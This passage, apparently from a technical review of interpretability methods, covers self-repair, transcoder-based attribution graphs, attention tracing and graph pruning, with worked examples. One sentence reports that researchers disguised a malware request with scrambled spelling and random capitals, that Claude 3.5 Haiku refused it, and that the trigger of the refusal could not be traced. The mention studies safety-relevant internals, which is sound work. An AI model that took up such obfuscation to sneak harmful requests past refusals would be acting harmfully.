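Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), run each search twice, once corrupting activations and once restoring them. They classify an edge as part of an AND gate if it appears only when corrupting, part of an OR gate if it appears only when restoring, and part of an "adder" if it appears both times. To test these labels in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges leading to the same node. The results fit the labels. Removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as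 removing two. Removing one edge of an OR gate did little damage, and removing two edges of an adder did much more than removing one.

In the indirect-object circuit, OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. This suggests that the OR gates are mostly backups. But the number of gates of each type depended heavily on the search method, so it can't be treated as a property of the model. For example, if one search keeps many more edges than the other, some adders will look like AND or OR gates. The scheme also doesn't cover other combinations, such as an output that needs exactly one of two inputs.

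### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates one component, later components often compensate. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. In the middle layers of their model, the compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that the effect came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

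Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found repair across several model families, but it varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct word's logit.

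Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. By one rough estimate, this accounts for up to about 30% of the repair on average.

Another cause, which they call anti-erasure, doesn't require nonlinearity. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This is the affine case with two opposing paths. The full gradient and patching agree on 0.3x, while the direct effect alone is x. A pruned trace that drops the path through the neuron would overstate the head's importance more than threefold.

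Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the models' true-or-false judgements. They then changed these neurons' signal in steps from normal to neutral to reversed, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed. If a unit responds only to a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump, while the contribution of a permanent counterweight should change linearly with the signal.

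Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), but the response levelled off outside the signal's normal range. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The evidence is limited to one main task and to units chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

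In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute repair to dormant backups. Removing the three Name Mover heads from GPT-2 small lowered its logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Researchers have proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone. To find backups, they ablate each head with and without the Name Movers present, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the Name Movers are absent. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model, 58% for integrated gradients over edges and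 50% for guessing.

GPT-2 small probably has both kinds of repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. But *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that two heads that normally suppress the predicted name account for 39% of the repair after the Name Movers are removed, and that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. Counterweights alone would therefore leave much of the repair unexplained.

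The balance also changes with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the correct name from six Pythia models. The removed heads directly contributed 0.5 logits in each model. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated fully for the loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, the logit difference still fell by about 0.38. One reason is that suppression normally lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had more suppression that could be reduced. The trend also appeared when they reduced the precision of the heads' weights instead of deleting the heads.

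The 12-billion-parameter model still repaired some of the damage, so this result may not mean that ablation is more trustworthy in larger models. In a second test, the other attention heads restored only a net 0.07 logits after a contribution of about 0.85 logits was removed. Yet preventing selected backup heads from responding increased the damage by 0.30 logits. The net repair may have been small because other heads' responses partly cancelled the backup heads' repair. The experiments covered only the indirect-object task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

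### Where each measure goes wrong

| Condition | Gradient times change | Patching one node | Integrated gradients | Keeping a few top paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine nodes, paths with one sign | Exact | Exact | Exact | Relative error equals the dropped share |
| Affine nodes, opposing paths | Exact total, but hides the paths | Exact total, but hides the paths | Exact total, but hides the paths | Error can far exceed the dropped share |
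| Saturation | Too small or too large | Exact | Exact total with enough steps | Local scores can omit a saturated path |
| OR gate, corrupting | Misses every input | Misses every input | Finds the inputs, but not the type of gate | One input can reproduce the output |
| AND gate, restoring | Misses every input | Misses every input | Finds the inputs, but not the type of gate | Local scores omit every input |
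| Permanent counterweight | Exact total if affine | Exact total, smaller than the direct effect | Exact total | Overstates a component if the counterweight is dropped |
| Dormant backup | Misses the backup | Misses the backup and understates the main component | Mostly misses the backup | Omits the backup |

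## Attribution graphs built on a linearised model

Attribution graphs bring a transformer closer to the affine case by rewriting it for a single prompt, so that each part has a linear direct effect on the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the standard version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

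One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs from features for the word, through features that promote its first letter, to the output. Building such a graph takes five steps:

1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's MLP layers.
2. Substitute the transcoders for the MLPs.
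3. Add error terms that restore the model's exact values on this prompt.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors.
5. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output.

The result is usually far too large to read, so the researchers then prune it.

### Transcoders in place of MLP layers

An MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. A transcoder is a much wider layer trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input with only a few units active at a time. Its units are called features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates for a given residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the output error plus a penalty on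 feature activity.

Dunefsky and colleagues developed the per-layer version, with a separate transcoder for each MLP. They wanted to describe connections between features that hold for every input. The ordinary gradient through an MLP can't do this because it changes with the input, so a connection that is strong on one prompt may be absent on another. With transcoders, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t at the same position is

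contribution = activation of s × (decoder of s · encoder of t)

Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is fixed once training ends. Researchers can therefore learn something about a feature without running the model on any text. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, the word pieces with the strongest connections included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds mainly to Polish surnames.

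Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn features that reconstruct a set of activations instead of approximating a layer's computation. In a blind test on 50 random features of each kind, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The difference is too small to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but they don't seem harder.

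Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. A feature still takes its input from one layer, but it has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

activations at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder of layer k × residual stream at layer k)

estimated MLP output at layer ℓ = the sum, over every layer k ≤ ℓ, of (decoder from k to ℓ) × (activations at layer k)

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero.

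Cross-layer features shorten the graph because models often strengthen the same concept in one layer after another. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up only of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 edges to 2.3. But the model may actually compute the steps in the longer chain. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, which the shorter graph can't show.

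Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Academic groups can train smaller ones. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained about a million features for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100s. The design is still changing. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets all layers share a total of 360 active features per token, which slightly improved both of the usual graph scores compared with fixing the number for each layer.

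### Two replacement models

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoders gives what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Attention works as usual, but every MLP output is now an estimate, and errors from earlier transcoders distort the inputs to later ones. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

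To exclude trivial cases, the researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. Still, a model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time on such prompts is a poor basis for explaining any one of the original's answers.

The graphs therefore use a second model, the local replacement model, which applies to one prompt only. At each layer and position, this model adds a constant equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model. On that prompt, all its activations and logits match the original exactly.

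This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence about mechanism. If a transcoder had learned nothing and always output zero, the error term would equal the whole MLP output, and the local model would still match the original perfectly. The 50% figure tests what the transcoders learned, whereas the exact match only ensures that the graph describes the original model's output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Testing whether the two models respond alike when something changes requires experiments on the original.

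### How the edges are computed

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another in the local replacement model. For a feature s and a later feature t,

edge from s to t = aₛ · the sum, over each layer ℓ that s writes to before t, of dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J▼(ℓ) eₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. J▼ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, that converts a change in the stream at the position of s into a change at the position of t. The triangle marks the stop-gradients, which means the backward pass treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation divisors as constants. If the source is an embedding or an error term, its own vector replaces the activation and decoder.

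With those parts constant, information can travel between s and t in only two ways. At each layer it either stays in the residual stream or moves through an attention head, so the Jacobian expands into

J▼ = the sum, over every route from s to t, of the product of its steps

Each edge in an attribution graph is a sum over many paths through the underlying network. At each layer, a path either follows the residual connection, which multiplies by the identity matrix, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies by the head's frozen attention weight and the fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. With 32 heads per layer and ten layers between the two ends of an edge, there are 33¹⁰ paths, or about 1.5 quadrillion, before counting token positions. Backpropagation adds up their contributions, so those with opposite signs can cancel within a single edge.

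For example, suppose a feature on an earlier word has activation 3, and two heads carry its output to the target. The first has an attention weight of 0.5, and its copying matrix combined with the decoder and encoder gives 2. The second has a weight of 0.25 and gives −1. The edge is 3 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 2.25. With three other inputs, the target receives:

| Source | Edge |
|---|---|
| Feature on an earlier word | 2.25 |
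| Feature on the same word | 1.00 |
| Token embedding | 0.25 |
| Error node | −0.50 |
| Total | 3.00 |

The total is the target's pre-activation, the input to JumpReLU. In an unpruned graph, every feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation. If the threshold here is 1, the feature is active at 3.

The threshold is the only nonlinearity left in the local model. Removing the earlier word's feature lowers the pre-activation to 0.75, below the threshold, so the target switches off and its activation falls by 3 rather than 2.25. The edges divide up the activity on this prompt exactly, but they don't always predict the effect of removing a feature.

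*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, published in 2024 like the work by Dunefsky and colleagues, also combined transcoders with fixed attention. The paper points out that the resulting graph is strictly linear for a given input, with no need to approximate any nonlinear function by its slope.

### How this differs from the full gradient

Both an edge and a full gradient are derivatives, but they hold different things constant:

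| Part of the model | Full gradient of the original | One edge in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Change in the information moved, plus change in the attention pattern | Change in the information moved |
| Normalisation | Change in the vector and in the divisor | Change in the vector |
| MLP layers in between | Included, using each MLP's slope at this input | Excluded; the effect appears as separate edges through features |
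| What the transcoder failed to learn | Included in the MLP's slope | Constant |

The third row is only a difference in how the graph records effects, because following its longer paths recovers the effects that pass through other features. The other three rows are real differences. Adding up every signed path in an unpruned graph gives the gradient of the local replacement model, which can differ from the original model's gradient however good the pruning is.

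In the acronym prompt, for instance, "National" had little influence on "DAG" in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly influences the attention patterns. If so, most of its effect falls in the part of the first row that the graph leaves out.

### What freezing attention hides

For some prompts, the graph omits the part of the computation that explains the output. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output, so it shows that the model said "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, which is obvious from the prompt. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not to another.

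The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question, where it matters more. The model had to pick the year in which World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, labelled A to C, and it correctly answered B. The graph traced the answer to the letter "B" in the list of options but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. It was therefore no help in checking whether the model had relied on knowledge or on a superficial cue. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases like these the graphs are "essentially useless".

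### Tracing the attention patterns

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method. A head's matching score between two positions, before softmax, comes from multiplying the stream at one position by a fixed matrix and then by the stream at the other. If each stream is a sum of features, plus a bias and an error, the score splits into one term for each pair:

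term for features i and j = aᵢ · aⱼ · (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Feature i is on the query side (the attending position) and j is on the key side. The a's are activations, the v's are feature vectors, and W is the head's query-key matrix. The terms add up to the score exactly, but a hundred active features on each side give 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions.

The researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. In the original graphs this is impractical because an edge may combine so many chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues get around this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in sequence, and each head's contribution is a separate term:

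head's contribution = aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ × copying matrix × vₛ) × attention weight

This gives up one of the main benefits of transcoders, which is that effects through the MLPs are linear. The method has to use gradients there instead, and these may hold only for the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues also tried replacing the attention layers or their outputs with learned features, which would have kept the transcoders, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

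On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new method found two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the title before a name and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. To test this, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the key-side input to 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

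For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature from option B to A or C shifted the model's answer. The extension thus explained what the heads attended to, but the researchers couldn't find out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

It also revealed how the model checks whether a colour fits an object. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Both answers depended on fairly generic features on the word "banana", but different heads carried the output of those features. One set of heads attends when the colour fits the object, and another when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the query-side input to these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. An ordinary attribution graph, made up of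 features and edges, would miss this distinction because it adds the heads together.

The method explains the matching scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. A head may attend to a word mainly because every alternative scored lower. Kamath and colleagues' method shows the negative terms that push attention away from a position, but finding the important ones still takes manual inspection.

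Public tools added attention later. In March 2026, Draye and colleagues still froze the attention patterns and listed attention attribution as an important next step. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a version that includes attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. It uses a technique from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) that replaces each attention layer with thousands of rarely active heads, each with a one-dimensional output. These heads appear in the graph as nodes alongside the transcoder features. Selecting a head shows the features, singly and in query-key pairs, that contributed most to where it attends. Because this approach also replaces attention with a learned approximation,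 errors could build up as they did for Kamath and colleagues.

### Errors with no explanation and features that stay off

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so every trace that reaches one stops there. How much this matters varies from prompt to prompt. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and random capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had presumably seen little text like this in training. This is a problem for safety work, where unusual inputs are often the ones that most need explaining. In a 2025 review with researchers from several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also report that error nodes are often too common for them to trace the important circuits.

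Attribution graphs also miss the role of features that are inactive on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. Suppose such a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the general context and −5 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Its pre-activation is −2, so its activation and all its outgoing edges are zero, and it doesn't appear in the graph. Without the suppression, it would have been active at 3 and might have stopped the model from answering. The suppression is therefore part of the reason the model answered, but a graph of active features can't show it.

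The gradient at the original prompt misses this too, because an inactive feature passes on no gradient. Comparing two prompts works better. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts naming Michael Jordan with prompts naming an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one of the two. Researchers can also add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but they must first suspect that it matters, and the transcoder has tens of millions of features. Lindsey and colleagues list finding important suppressive edges as an open problem.

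### Neurons instead of learned features

Many of these problems come from the transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did without one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They built graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, so they had no dictionary to train, and scored the neurons with RelP, the modified gradient described earlier.

Their main test used verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each position. In a good circuit, replacing every neuron outside it with an average value should preserve the model's preference for the correct verb form, and replacing the neurons inside it should destroy that preference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both criteria. SAE features needed circuits of similar size. The attention heads kept working normally throughout, so the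 100 neurons, a small part of the MLP computation, don't fully explain how the model does the task.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, which Arora and colleagues attribute partly to the choice of activations. Those comparisons used the MLP's output, after its second matrix, and circuits built there were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons' activations before that matrix. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favours using individual neurons for distinct purposes. The second matrix then mixes the neurons' activations, so no single coordinate of the output is special in this way.

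Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known case study. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers had found features for each step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, tracing gave 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku. Changing the strength of five of the groups changed the answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital.

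The argument for neurons is that they belong to the original model. This means there are no reconstruction errors or error nodes, and researchers can trace a model at any stage of training without fitting a new dictionary each time. Learned features also have faults. They can split one concept into many narrow ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Learned features can also hide structure. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, while transcoder graphs of addition show lookup tables for particular pairs of numbers.

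The main argument for transcoders is that their units are easier to interpret than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder scored clearly higher than neurons on automated measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison set weakly active neurons to zero and never tried gradient-based tracing on all the neurons. Their criticism of the comparison between graphs is fair, but it doesn't show that individual neurons are any easier to interpret. The agreement test measures how many units control an answer, so even a neuron that responds to three unrelated concepts can pass it. In the Dallas example, the researchers set aside most of the traced neurons, and one of the two they labelled "Dallas" responds mainly to Houston.

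Transcoders also keep the advantage that Dunefsky and colleagues built them for, which is that part of the connection between two features at the same position is the same for every prompt. In the neuron graphs, the method freezes each neuron's activation function at its value on the current prompt, so the weight of a path through that neuron has to be recomputed for each new prompt.

Arora and colleagues use neurons but also freeze the attention patterns, so a neuron graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt would still not show how those patterns were computed. The graphs are also large. When they tested edges instead of neurons, they needed about 100,000 to preserve 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Direct edges, which exclude effects passing through other neurons, did better in that test than edges that include those effects, which supports the way Ameisen and colleagues define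 an edge.

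## How attribution graphs are pruned and what is lost

An attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their procedure, which several other groups have adopted, ranks nodes by a score called graph influence. The score ignores signs, so it measures how strongly a node is connected to the output but not whether the node raises or lowers the output.

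### Graph influence

The procedure has five steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1.
3. For each node, add up the strengths of all its paths to the output.
4. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the influence.
5. Keep the highest-scoring edges between those nodes that account for 98% of what remains.

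The third step takes one matrix inversion. Let A be the matrix of normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source, so that A[t, s] is the share of t's input that comes from s. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A² then holds the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. With I as the identity matrix, the sum is

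B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A graph usually includes several possible next tokens, so a node's influence is a weighted sum over them:

influence of s = the sum, over every output o, of (probability of o) × B[o, s]

This calculation uses the rows of B that belong to the outputs, as Ameisen and colleagues describe in their text. Their published pseudocode, as written, multiplies B by the probabilities from the other side, which gives the influence of the outputs on each node. That influence is always zero because nothing comes after an output.

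A node's influence can also be understood as the probability that a random walk backwards from an output passes through it. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends when it reaches a token or an error node, since neither has inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a graph has one output, L, which receives +6 from feature F1, −3 from feature F2 and +1 from an error node. F1 receives 4 from token E1 and 1 from another error node. F2 receives 2 from E1 and 2 from token E2.

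The absolute values of the inputs to L total 10, so their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. F1 gets 0.8 of its input from E1 and 0.2 from the error node, while F2 gets half of its input from each token. E1 reaches L through both features, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63.

| Node | Graph influence | Running share of the total | Signed contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.63 | 33.2% | +3.3 |
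| F1 | 0.60 | 64.7% | +6.0 |
| F2 | 0.30 | 80.5% | −3.0 |
| E2 | 0.15 | 88.4% | −1.5 |
| Error node into F1 | 0.12 | 94.7% | +1.2 |
| Error node into L | 0.10 | 100% | +1.0 |

E1 adds 4.8 to L through F1 and subtracts 1.5 through F2, for a signed contribution of +3.3. E2 only lowers the output, but its influence is positive like all the others.

The influences add up to 1.90 rather than 1 because each path counts once for every node it passes through on its way to L. Keeping 80% of the influence therefore does not mean keeping 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues say that their thresholds correspond only "very roughly" to the share of influence lost.

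In this example, the result depends on the exact cut-off rule. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the smallest number of top nodes whose combined share reaches 80%, which would be E1, F1 and F2. The pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes only while the running share is at most 80%, so it would stop after F1, at 64.7%, and drop the only feature that opposes the output. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, one node more or less will usually make little difference.

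Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative weights to zero instead of taking their absolute values. F2 would then have no influence and would be pruned at any threshold.

The fifth step scores each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence:

edge score = A[t, s] × influence of t

For this step, the algorithm sets each output's influence to its probability and recomputes the shares using only the surviving nodes. If those are E1, F1, F2 and L, the four edges between them have scores of 0.67, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33, and all four are needed to reach 98%. But E1 now appears to supply all of F2's input, when it actually supplies half.

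### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from nodes that researchers can interpret. One, the replacement score, is the share of path strength that runs from tokens to the output through features only. It equals the chance that the backward walk ends at a token rather than an error node. In the example, it is 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node with inputs, it takes the share that comes from features or tokens, then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence. L has a share of 0.9 and a weight of 1, F1 has 0.8 and 0.6, and F2 has 1 and 0.3:

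completeness = (0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.88

With these definitions, the two scores are linked by the average length of the backward walk, which is 1.90 steps here:

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / average number of steps

Long paths can therefore lower the replacement score while completeness stays high. Each extra step is another chance to pass through an error node, and one error node disqualifies the whole path. This probably explains a result from Ameisen and colleagues for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Completeness was similar for cross-layer transcoders (0.80) and per-layer transcoders (0.78), but replacement was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, whose graphs have longer paths.

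Researchers measure what pruning loses by counting the dropped nodes as errors and recomputing the replacement and completeness scores. Dropping F2 lowers the replacement score from 0.78 to 0.48 and completeness from 0.88 to 0.68. The remaining inputs to L then sum to 7, but the true total is 4.

Neither score shows whether pruning made the total too high or too low. In the example, removing F2's contribution of −3 leaves 7 when the true total is 4, which is 75% too high. If F2 had contributed +3 instead, the true total would have been 10 and the remaining 7 would have been 30% too low, but both scores would have fallen by the same amount.

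The scores are also hard to compare between kinds of graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because it approximates nothing. A fair comparison has to use the same number of active units. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders beat the neurons but another did not. *Cross-Layer TopK* found a similar effect among transcoders. The design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, which the paper attributes to its 452 active features per token, versus 360 for the best design.

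### Choosing a threshold

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", at four thresholds. The model completes the prompt with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default threshold is already past the point where nodes can be removed with little loss of completeness.

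With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, though this depends on prompt length. If edges were spread evenly, removing nine in ten nodes would cut the number of edges by a factor of about 100. The edge-pruning step would then cut it by another factor of 5 while removing only 2% of the remaining edge score. Most edges between important nodes are therefore very weak.

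Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs readable, and they call the thresholds arbitrary. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same thresholds, 80% and 98%. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% for features and 95% for edges, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps features up to 95% by default. On the acronym prompt, a threshold of 80% leaves 55 nodes and one of 95% leaves 236, so graphs from different papers may not be comparable in size or detail.

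Computing the full graph takes too long for long prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and trace back only from the nodes that currently look most influential, until they have traced a set number. They count untraced nodes as errors. Because this prunes the graph before it has been fully computed, a node whose influence comes mainly through untraced nodes may never be found.

### How far the signed sum moves

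Dropping F2 changed the total by 75%, but the example was built to have a strong opposing input. *DifFRACT* (2026) measured the change in real graphs for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model that processes text and image in two parallel streams. The researchers built graphs for 86 features, pruned them by graph influence at the usual thresholds of 80% and 98%, and compared the signed sum of each target feature's inputs with the true value.

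| Target feature | Average error before pruning | Average error after pruning | Largest error after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the image stream (51) | 7.9% | 12.4% | 30.6% |
| In the text stream (35) | 5.1% | 9.1% | 29.1% |

The sums were already slightly off before pruning because the software discards very small edges. Pruning added about 4 percentage points to the error on average. For some targets it reduced the error, because removing those inputs happened to offset the earlier loss. *DifFRACT* rightly treats this as an accident, not as a sign that the pruned graph explains those targets better.

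These losses are much smaller than in the example, but the pruning was also much lighter. It removed only about 60% of the nodes and 90% of the edges, and it never removed error nodes. The test also covers only the inputs to the target. Every other feature in the graph has its own sum of inputs, which pruning can also change. The 86 targets came from the paper's case studies, so they are not a random sample.

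Before pruning, *DifFRACT* merges all occurrences of a feature at different positions in the image or text by adding up their signed edges. This preserves the total effect, but if a feature raises the target at one position and lowers it at another, the merged edge can be small, and pruning may then drop the feature.

Even when a pruned graph's sum is accurate, its features may account for only part of the total. In the pruned graphs for image targets, features supplied 46% of the target's input on average, and error nodes supplied 30%. For text targets, the figures were 84% and 3.5%.

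### From the pruned graph to the diagram

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The diagrams in published case studies are much smaller, because researchers select and group the nodes by hand. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues combine the three into one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

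They deliberately don't measure how much of the output these diagrams explain. The diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. This is reasonable for presentation, but the completeness scores above apply to the pruned graph, not to the diagram most readers see.

Neuronpedia computes completeness and replacement scores for a hand-picked selection of features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes completeness as counting only inputs that come from the grouped features, and replacement as counting only influence that flows through them. These scores at least show how much the final selection leaves out, although they also ignore signs.

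### Parts that matter only together

Graph influence gives each node one score, based on the network as it ran. A low-scoring node may still be essential in combination with others. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, try to rescue such nodes when selecting features from cross-layer transcoders. They first score every feature with a version of attribution patching and keep a fixed number per prompt. For features near the cut-off, they then test pairs by patching:

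synergy of b and c = recovery with both − recovery with b alone − recovery with c alone

"Recovery" is how much of the original behaviour returns. A feature near the cut-off moves up the ranking if its synergy with a sample of the top features is positive. In Llama-3.2-1B, this kept a feature for words starting with J that would otherwise have been pruned. On names such as "Jacob", this feature strengthened the effect of a later feature for given names, which had already been selected.

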